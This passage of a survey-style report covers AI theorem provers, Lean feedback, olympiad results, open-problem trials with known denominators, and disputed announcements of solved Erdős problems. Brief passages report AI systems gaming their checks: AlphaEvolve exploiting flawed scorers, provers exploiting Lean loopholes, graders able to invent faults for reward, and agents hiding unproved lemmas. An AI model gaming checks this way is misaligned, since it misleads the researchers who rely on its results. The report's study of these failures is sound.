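| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row took 1,000 times as much chip time as the second and gained about 15 to 17 percentage points on the harder sets. At 500 TPU-days each, the 189 Putnam problems come to 94,500 TPU-days, more than the entire main training run. Checking was nearly free, so almost all the expense was in finding the proofs, as expected from the formula for the cost of a correct answer.

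For the 2024 IMO, DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one combinatorics problem took them more than a day. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that..."). For each of these, Gemini produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to Problem 6, the hardest.

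AlphaProof proved three of the five after training for two or three days on variants of each one. One was the sixth problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. On the past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of those in number theory and algebra but only 20% in combinatorics, which was also the translator's weakest subject. Perhaps a prover that learns through Lean is worst at the mathematics that is most awkward to express in Lean, but combinatorics may simply be hard for AI.

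### Later provers and their scores

Learning from Lean's feedback is only one part of building a strong prover. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported the gains from each training stage in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024). Its base model solved nearly a third of miniF2F. Fine-tuning on example proofs raised that to roughly half, and reinforcement learning against Lean then brought the average to 51.6%. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from imitating proofs. But the DeepSeek team found that reinforcement learning helped regardless of how many attempts the model had, which they took as a sign of a real gain in ability.

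miniF2F soon became too easy to tell strong provers apart. In April 2025 the next version reached 88.9% with up to 8,192 attempts at each problem, according to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), but by Hubert and colleagues' count it had proved only 5.3% of their Putnam problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that learns to repair its own proofs, led the open models on PutnamBench for a while with 86 problems, about 13%, as *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) recounts. In July 2025 ByteDance went past 50%. Its prover writes a proof as a series of lemmas and revises them in response to Lean. *Seed-Prover* (2025) also gives a figure of 78.1% for past IMO problems that people had put into Lean.

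That system also proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Harmonic, an American company, reached gold-medal standard at the same contest with formal proofs from its prover, Aristotle, which builds a proof step by step with a tree search. In *Aristotle* (2025), the Harmonic team point out that the two companies had arrived at much the same method. Both systems reason in ordinary language, break the problem into lemmas and use reinforcement learning on Lean's feedback, a combination the team call crucial. The agreement between the two teams suggests that the combination matters, but it doesn't show which part produced the results.

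ByteDance's next prover, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), earned a reward of 1 for an attempt if Lean accepted the proof and −1 otherwise. Over about 1,000 training steps, the share of training problems it solved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt also shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and used Lean and other tools about 10 times instead of 15. The team attribute the improvement to well-chosen practice problems and the accuracy of Lean's verdicts, but they didn't run an experiment that separates the two.

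Practice also improved the model on problems outside the training set. The trained model alone proved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, while the entire earlier system proved 331 using far more computing power. The team had chosen the best version of the model by its score on 200 of these problems, so 359 slightly overstates its performance. The full system, which adds a second model to plan the proofs, proved 580, or 87.9%. On harder material its score fell to 80% on a benchmark of graduate-level algebra and 33% on one at the level of doctoral exams and beyond. The team attributed this partly to gaps in Mathlib.

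By September 2026, five systems had reported proofs of all 672 problems in PutnamBench's current Lean version, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). The problems go back to 1962, and a model may have read prose solutions to many of them, in which case the benchmark partly tests translation into Lean. New competitions are a better test. On the December 2025 Putnam, Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, proved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent worked from ByteDance's formal statements of the problems. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that the system took half an hour on each of its two quickest problems and 34 hours on the one Seed-Prover 1.5 had failed to prove.

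These scores count proofs that Lean accepted. Some provers have learned to exploit loopholes in the checking, which the audits below cover.

### What Lean's error messages add

A model can also use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative ablation of this feedback in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. They started with general-purpose language models that had no special training in Lean, added one kind of help at a time, and tested each version on 100 random PutnamBench problems.

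In the simplest version, a model wrote complete proofs with no feedback. Every model tested proved only about 5% of the theorems, even with 20 attempts at each. In the next version, the model used Lean's error messages to revise its previous attempt over many rounds. This produced the largest gain of any component and was enough by itself to beat many provers with more complicated designs. Letting the model keep a notebook of lessons from its failures gave the second-largest gain, and tools for searching Mathlib and the web gave a smaller one.

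The complete agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, proved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench in a single run of up to 50 rounds. Across the benchmarks Requena and colleagues tried, it cost an average of $12.60 per problem, including the failures. The 5% and the 54.7% aren't strictly comparable, because the second figure comes from the full set of problems and a model that was allowed more thinking, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain it.

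The formula in the theory section assumed independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. In these experiments, repeating independent attempts was nearly useless on hard theorems, because a model with no real chance on its first attempt still had none on its twentieth. Error messages helped these models much more than bare verdicts did, because an error message improves the next attempt, while a verdict can only pick out a success that has already happened.

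It is less clear that the messages made the models better at mathematics. According to Requena and colleagues, the largest sources of error were wrong names for Mathlib's theorems and tactics, and wrong uses of them. Google's Gemini models proved only about a third as many theorems as the Claude models, largely because they kept calling on parts of Lean and Mathlib that were out of date or didn't exist. Such mistakes made up 56% of one Gemini model's errors and 33% of the other's, against about 1% or less for the Claude models. These problems don't arise when a mathematician writes a proof in prose. Requena and colleagues regard getting Lean code to compile as the main bottleneck, ahead of working out the argument. Their ablation therefore shows that Lean's feedback helps models a great deal in writing Lean, but not whether it helps them find a proof.

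Feedback makes much less difference to a model that already writes Lean well. *Gödel's Poetry* reports that Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 attempts per problem, proved 88.1% of miniF2F without correcting itself and 90.4% when it could revise its proofs using Lean's feedback. Revision therefore removed about a fifth of its failures. A harder benchmark would have left more room for improvement.

### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

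OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 IMO (Chen 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), with prose proofs graded by humans. According to *Aristotle*, OpenAI's entry was a reasoning model built for general use, while DeepMind gave its Gemini Deep Think model extra training in mathematics. A year earlier, DeepMind had relied on Lean. Experts translated the problems by hand, and the proofs took days. DeepMind scored seven points higher after moving to prose. This would be surprising if learning from a proof checker were the main reason for AI's progress in mathematics.

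A model that writes prose can still learn from automatic rewards. The simplest method is answer matching, which rewards the model when its answer to a problem matches the known numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was enough to take language models from poor results to near-perfect scores on several school competitions within a year. But a model can get the right number by faulty reasoning, and proof problems have no number to match. Models trained this way were also bad at judging proofs, often approving ones with obvious flaws.

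Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader had to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction came. Because it could get a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults, they trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real. The second grader's average rating of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores were no less accurate.

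The model that writes the proofs then trained on the grader's scores. It also had to assess its own proofs, and Shao and colleagues designed the reward to favour honest assessments. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. For a proof worth 0.5, the model receives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62 if its self-assessment describes the faults accurately, and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect.

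As the proofs improved, their remaining mistakes became harder to see, and the grader needed new examples. In the last two rounds of training, no person marked these examples. The system graded each proof many times and had other copies of itself check the faults it found. A proof received the lowest score it was given if enough of the gradings with that score held up, and it counted as correct if the checks found no valid fault. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a proof with a flaw that the grader can't see can still enter the training data labelled as correct, which a kernel would prevent. Avestimehr and colleagues warned about such errors in their model of a system that retrains on its own accepted answers.

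On the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. It then revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 gradings. A wrong proof with an even chance of passing each grading would almost never pass all 64 if the gradings were independent. But the same model does all the grading, so a mistake it can't recognise may pass every time. The checking also takes a lot of computation, with 4,096 gradings before the first revision.

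The model still solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, which is gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians mark the competition proofs.

In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the ByteDance team ask whether formal proving is still worth pursuing. DeepSeek's prose system had nearly perfect marks on the 2024 Putnam, while AlphaProof, with 500 TPU-days per problem, had proved 56% of a Putnam set that the team consider easier on average. The comparison isn't quite fair to Lean, since AlphaProof's small network was more than a year older. The team argue that formal proving is still worthwhile because a model practising in Lean always gets accurate feedback.

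Even so, their own prover doesn't rely on Lean alone. It starts with a proof in prose, which a second model, the sketch model, turns into a Lean outline with `sorry` in place of the proofs of the lemmas. In training, an outline earns a reward only if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model judge scores it at least 0.7. If the prose prover finds any lemma to be false, the outline fails at once. The team found it more efficient to refute bad lemmas in prose than with the Lean prover. Lean can check a formal disproof with very little computation, but finding and writing one takes more work than making a fallible judgment in prose.

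### What the 2026 olympiad adds

By July 2026, AI systems had little room left to improve their IMO scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced perfect scores on that year's problems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to RedNote, companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and their models had to solve them by a deadline without human help. RedNote said its model's solutions went to the IMO organisers for marking.

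Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. The test was informal, but it fits with the official results. In 2025, OpenAI, DeepMind, ByteDance and DeepSeek all failed to solve the same contest problem. In 2026, at least two companies, and probably more, solved every problem.

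These scores provide very little evidence about the role of proof checkers. A company can train a model on millions of Lean proofs and still submit its olympiad answers in prose, or train it entirely on prose and use Lean at the end. Systems of both kinds now get perfect scores, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the two approaches or rank them.

### Was the checker necessary?

Formal checking wasn't necessary for olympiad mathematics. Shao and colleagues describe a training method that uses no proof assistant, and it produced gold-medal work in the same year as the best Lean provers did. OpenAI's and DeepMind's results support the same conclusion, though neither company has described its training as fully.

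But this counts against a narrow version of the claim about easy verification, which attributes the progress to the kernel. All of the successful systems whose training is public had some automatic check, whether a kernel, an answer key or a trained grader. Shao and colleagues built their grader because models that couldn't tell good proofs from bad ones had stopped improving at proof. That supports the broader idea that AI learns fastest where its work can be checked automatically, but it also makes the idea harder to test. The first of the four predictions in the theory section was that AI would advance faster where checking is easy, and mathematics is less of a special case if a laboratory can train a passable grader for any subject in which experts agree on what good work looks like.

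Unlike a kernel, a trained grader requires experts to mark the first examples reliably. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is complete, so their marks are probably more consistent than those for a legal argument or a business plan. The method may therefore transfer less well to other fields than DeepSeek's success suggests.

The evidence that a checker helps is strongest for formal proof itself. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover 1.5 both improved steadily as they trained on feedback from Lean, and Requena and colleagues' agent did far better with error messages than without. None of these experiments measured whether training on formal proofs also makes a model better at writing proofs in prose. That would be the most useful ablation, because without it, it remains possible that much of the training went into learning the Lean language.

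There is a good case that formal checking is becoming useful mainly for confirming proofs that have already been found. In 2024 a prover needed its own large training run to write Lean well. Less than two years later, Requena and colleagues got 54.7% on PutnamBench from a general model in a simple loop, about the same as AlphaProof at its highest-compute setting (on a somewhat different set of problems). On LeanCat, a benchmark in category theory, their agent proved 59% of the theorems, while the same model without the loop proved 12% in four attempts. If general models keep improving at this, a laboratory could train its system on prose, have it find a proof in prose, and then ask it for a Lean version. The checker would then add little to the system's ability and would mainly help convince other people that the result is correct.

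An olympiad is a poor place to look for that second benefit, because each system submits only six solutions, and experienced graders with a marking scheme can read them all in about an afternoon. A grader that accepts one in a hundred wrong proofs is adequate when most of the proofs are right. As calculated in the theory section, the same grader does badly when only one candidate in 500 is right. Open problems are usually closer to that case, since they have no marking scheme and most attempts fail.

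## Trials on sets of open problems with a known denominator

Suppose one company tries ten open problems and solves five, while another tries 5,000 and solves five. Both can announce five solved problems, although the first system would help many mathematicians and the second almost none. Easy checking makes the second case more likely, because a failed search uses only computing time and nobody has to read its output. Companies also have little reason to publish failures. To tell the two companies apart, an outsider needs the denominator, the number of problems each one tried.

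Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states, without giving numbers, the general conjecture that some AI tools will do some research-level tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. A single solved problem supports the conjecture but doesn't show the success rate. A few trials do measure it, and some of them also give the cost and the amount of human help.

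### Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,200 of them on a website. Volunteers have written some of them in Lean for an open library, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. In early February 2026 the library held 353 statements of Erdős problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*.

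The agent starts from a Lean file that contains the statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go. Several copies of a Gemini model edit the file, compile it and use Lean's error messages to decide on the next edit. They can pass small gaps to AlphaProof, the olympiad prover. Lean can only accept or reject a whole proof, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks the unfinished proofs by how promising they look, and the copies mostly continue from the higher-ranked ones. The search on a problem stops after 3,000 rounds. A separate program, SafeVerify, then checks that a finished proof still proves the original statement and adds no axioms.

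The agent proved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%, with no human guidance during the search. Experts on the team checked that a Lean statement matched the question in words only after the agent had proved it, which saved a lot of human time because they had to check nine statements instead of 353. A wrong statement among the other 344 wasted computing time or, at worst, kept the agent from solving a problem it could have solved.

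Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace the nine statements to seven problems and count four of those as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended, one still has an open part, and for one the agent proved only a variant. Four out of 353 would be an unfair success rate, though, since the 353 also include separate parts and variants of single problems.

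Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the best unfinished proofs for a sample of the failures. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved, marked `sorry`. Other attempts relied on "known results" that turned out not to exist. A hurried reader could miss either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean the `sorry` stays in the file, so neither could pass as a proof.

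### What a success costs when the failures count

DeepMind's reported cost, a few hundred dollars per problem, is the cost of searches that succeeded. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that it leaves out the considerable expense of finding out which problems the agent could solve. Their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that every search cost $300, whether or not it succeeded. Then one success cost

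353 × $300 / 9 ≈ $11,800

The failed searches probably cost more than the successful ones, because they ran until the limit. If each failure cost $1,000, the figure rises to about $38,500. If only the four unambiguous solutions count, the $300 assumption gives about $26,500.

If an expert, rather than Lean, had checked the output of every search at $2,000 each, the price used in the theory section, each success would have cost 353 × $2,300 / 9, or about $90,200. That is nearly eight times the $11,800 it cost with Lean, but the comparison exaggerates the saving, because a system that writes prose can hold back the answers it has least confidence in.

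In an earlier DeepMind project without Lean, a Gemini model worked through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open and wrote its answers in prose. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), people graded 200 of the solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct", so they graded about 15 answers for each useful one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the model had found some of the 13 solutions in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

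These results fit the second prediction in the theory section, that low success rates are tolerable when checking takes little effort. The experts in the Lean trial never saw the failed attempts, while the graders of the prose answers spent most of their time on failed attempts.

### The same checker with better models

DeepMind's second trial used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the prime numbers, with facts and conjectures about each. From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini picked 500 that were not famous and looked suitable for automatic proof. It then translated them into Lean, and eight were dropped because of technical problems. Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence (1, 4 and 9 for the square numbers, for instance), which catches many bad translations.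 The agent proved 44 of the 492 conjectures, about 9%, and a manual review found all 44 to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 Lean statements to ordinary commercial models in a much simpler loop, with one attempt and at most $50 per conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. More elaborate agent designs and access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference on a random sample of 100 of the conjectures.

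Both trials used SafeVerify and the same statements, so the checker can't explain why the success rate more than tripled. Most of the gain probably came from the models, which were a few months newer than DeepMind's. Tsoukalas and colleagues also found that success depended on the model. They replaced their main model with smaller Gemini models, which had the same access to Lean and 100 attempts at each of the nine solved Erdős statements, but the smaller models solved none.

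Adamczewski puts the average cost of a resolved conjecture at $6 to $10, depending on the model, and DeepMind's researchers estimated about $10 for theirs. These averages leave out the failures. If all 345 of Claude's failed attempts used their full $50, they cost $17,250, compared with about $1,470 for the successes, which brings the total to about $127 per resolved conjecture. That is still cheap, but most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For nearly half of them, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no references or links, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them.

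### Harder problems and repeated attempts

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A proof counted if it passed Comparator, a checker from Lean's developers that does the same job as SafeVerify. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

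Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it resolved three more problems. One was Erdős's problem number 1, which dates from 1931. The problem is to find how large the largest of n positive whole numbers must be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The first n powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Erdős thought the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

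The last column of this table divides the cost of a whole trial, including failures, by the number of successes.

| Trial | Tried | Resolved | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | a few hundred dollars | about $11,800, if every run cost $300 |
| Adamczewski, OEIS conjectures, Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 147 | $10 on average | up to about $127 |
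| Adamczewski and Bloom, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, all attempts | 68 | 5 | $47 to $1,384 | more than $44,000 |

The repeated attempts also show that the chance of success varied widely between conjectures, so the 3% success rate doesn't apply to each attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. On 56 others it made 172 complete attempts without success. Only three conjectures had mixed results, with one success in three attempts or two in four. As in Requena and colleagues' Putnam experiments, repeated attempts mostly didn't help, because the model could solve a few problems fairly reliably and most of them not at all. Trying the same problem again therefore achieves less than trying the next one. A cheap checker is valuable because it lets someone run a model over a whole list to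 find the few problems it can solve.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep at Meta, reported in *h1*. Their simple loop with GPT-5.6 Sol settled 8 of 236 targets (3.4%) that the Formal Conjectures library listed as open. On five of the Erdős problems from DeepMind's trial, the loop, running DeepMind's Gemini model, did at least as well as the elaborate agent and cost less. They also found that letting one attempt run longer could be cheaper than starting again several times.

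### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project had a complete denominator from the start because its organisers set out to answer every question of one kind. An equational law is an identity, such as x∗y = y∗x, that may hold for a rule ∗ that combines two elements of a set to give an element of the same set. For each ordered pair of different laws, the question is whether every rule that obeys the first must also obey the second. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) covers the 4,694 simplest laws, which give 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

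One of these questions is whether the law x∗y = y∗x implies the law x∗(y∗z) = (x∗y)∗z. The game of rock, paper, scissors shows that it doesn't. Let x∗y be the winner when x plays y, with x∗x = x. The order of the players doesn't matter, so x∗y = y∗x. But rock∗(paper∗scissors) is rock, while (rock∗paper)∗scissors is scissors, so the second law fails.

The project settled all 22 million questions with a mixture of human and automated proofs, and Lean checked every one, which no group of referees could have done. But the 100% success rate is weak evidence about hard problems, since many of the questions are easy and one answer often settles others. For example, proofs that law A implies law B and that law B implies law C also establish that A implies C.

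### Problems where a program scores the answer

For some problems, the answer is an object, such as an arrangement of points or an algorithm, and an ordinary program, called the scorer, can measure how good it is. Google's AlphaEvolve, Wei's example in the theory section, works on such problems. Its language model usually writes search programs, and each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

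AlphaEvolve's best-known result, from May 2025, is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by expanding the algebra and comparing the 16 entries of the result with those given by the standard method.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported on all of them, including those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most, improved on it in several cases, and fell short on others. Preparing a problem usually took a person up to a few hours. On one simple inequality, a small model beat the published bound for a few dollars of computing.

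AlphaEvolve also always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt. In one experiment, it searched for small sets with a certain geometric property and got stuck on sets much larger than the smallest known. When the researchers told it only that smaller sets were possible, it immediately found much smaller ones and eventually matched the record. The results counted as "solved by AlphaEvolve" therefore include different amounts of human help.

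Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring rather than the mathematics. For example, a scorer meant to check that a function is positive everywhere may test it at only finitely many points. The search can then produce a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao, one of the four researchers, also mentions degenerate solutions and overly forgiving tests of approximate answers. Each new problem needs its own scorer, which can have its own flaws, while the same kernel checks every theorem in Lean.

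Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has the same difficulty with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 unsolved problems with a custom verifier for each. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* describes one purpose of the set as providing a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, but that denominator has changed several times. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers might miss correct solutions, and a third because it was not notable enough. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch's estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution that the verifier can accept. A formal statement avoids this problem because a model can also prove that the conjecture is false.

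The number of problems that AI has solved depends on how Epoch assigns credit, so it can rise without any new mathematics. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668×668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally marked it as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. A day earlier Epoch had marked a problem about a symmetry group called M23 as solved by humans, because the team could not say where the human reasoning ended and the AI's began. In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", changed the status of several problems, and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes or no. Epoch also stopped showing failed AI attempts in June, which makes it harder to see how much effort went into each success.

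### Referees in place of a checker

The First Proof project relies on human judges. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (February 2026). They already knew the answers but had never posted them online, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the questions. They set no rules and graded nothing. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the more formal benchmark that followed between March and June.

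Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems. Thirty expert referees read the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who or what had written them. At least one system got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. This is far above the rates on the open Erdős problems, but each of the ten had a short proof that its contributor had already found, while nobody knows whether a given Erdős problem is within reach.

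The 39 submissions required between 78 and 117 referee reports, and each added system would need reports on about ten more submissions. Testing a new system on *FrontierMath Erdős* needs no referees. Unlike a kernel, though, the referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, could ask for revisions to a flawed proof, and could judge work in any field, including those whose definitions don't exist in Lean.

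### Formal coverage decides what gets tried

A Lean-based agent can attempt only problems that someone has stated in Lean. DeepMind's 353 statements came from a catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers chose which ones to formalise, and that this favours problems that are easy to state formally. Their OEIS trial favoured suitable problems even more, because Gemini chose conjectures that looked like good candidates for automatic proof. The success rates therefore describe problems that suit Lean, and the rates for typical problems in a field such as geometry may be very different. Such trials tend to leave out problems like the Hodge conjecture, which takes more than 10,000 lines just to state.

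The trials also draw on the same library, Formal Conjectures. It was the source of DeepMind's Erdős statements, Moalla and colleagues' targets, and 50 of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and it hosts the OEIS conjectures that Adamczewski reused. The four teams' findings that AI can settle some open problems in Lean are therefore weaker evidence than the same findings on four separate samples of mathematics would be.

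Some questions have to be reworded to fit the format. One asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so *FrontierMath Erdős* replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each number. The format also gives no credit for partial insights that mathematicians value. For example, a model would score zero for showing that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, although specialists might regard that as the most that can be said about the conjecture for now.

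Even a problem with a good formal statement can have a proof that is hard to write in Lean, because the proof may rely on standard results not yet in Mathlib. Georgiev and colleagues had this difficulty after AlphaEvolve found new examples of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite version of space. In three dimensions, another Google system, Deep Think, proved a result about the size of the sets, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for the same reason. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents succeeded mostly in areas where Mathlib is mature, such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation.

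Autoformalization is widening coverage. Adamczewski and Bloom used it for the 18 conjectures that the library lacked, and Bloom read each result to check that it matched the original problem. Without this check, an agent may solve the wrong problem. Moalla and colleagues' agent disproved the library's version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have known to be true for about two decades, because the formal statement lacked a condition. The maintainers have since corrected most of the faulty statements that the agent found.

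## Counts of solved problems across mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Most of the results that changed mathematicians' opinion of AI came from outside any trial. A company or a hobbyist announced that an AI system had solved an open problem, and other people then argued about whether it had. The number of such announcements rose very fast in 2026, but it is harder to find out how many of the results were new, correct and complete, and whether easy checking had much to do with the rise.

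### Problems that only looked open

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom started a website of Erdős problems in early 2023 for personal use. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", or five to six a month. Some had been solved years earlier, and the new status meant only that someone had rediscovered or verified the solution. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, and amateurs and professionals began to work on the problems together. Boris, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, attributes the faster progress to people discovering problems they could solve but hadn't known about. The number of solved problems was therefore already rising for reasons that had little to do with AI or proof checkers.

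In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom had not seen a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, conceded the point and Weil deleted the post.

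A proof checker such as Lean would not have caught this mistake, because a proof from a forgotten paper is still correct. To learn whether a result is new, someone has to search the literature, and for an obscure problem that can be harder than checking the proof. The mistake kept happening. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which looked like the first that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. DeepMind's prose run on the site's open conjectures had the same difficulty. According to Quanta Magazine, only four of its 13 correct answers were new.

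### The first results that held up

Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress if they mentioned that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts as if the problem were easier than it was. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, a question about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, to confirm the argument.

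Price, who left university before finishing a degree, says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. A formal check clearly helps people in his position, because experts have little reason to read an unknown amateur's AI-written proof. But Price made considerable progress without one by giving each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asking it to look for errors, and repeating this until the solution seemed to hold. He and Barreto then found mathematicians willing to check it. Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman are co-authors of a May 2026 paper that settles problem 1196, one of Price and Barreto's more significant results.

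On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős, from 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can give five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε. Few specialists had expected the conjecture to be false.

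OpenAI released the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed its correctness and importance and simplified the argument. Timothy Gowers wrote there that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended accepting it. Within weeks other mathematicians had improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove another old conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. Human experts, not a proof assistant's kernel, vouched for the most important AI proof up to that time. A result this important justifies the attention of nine leading mathematicians, but they could not check hundreds of proofs this way.

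eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and that OpenAI was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems". Without the size of that collection, we can't calculate a success rate, and the result is what Epoch AI calls an existence proof.

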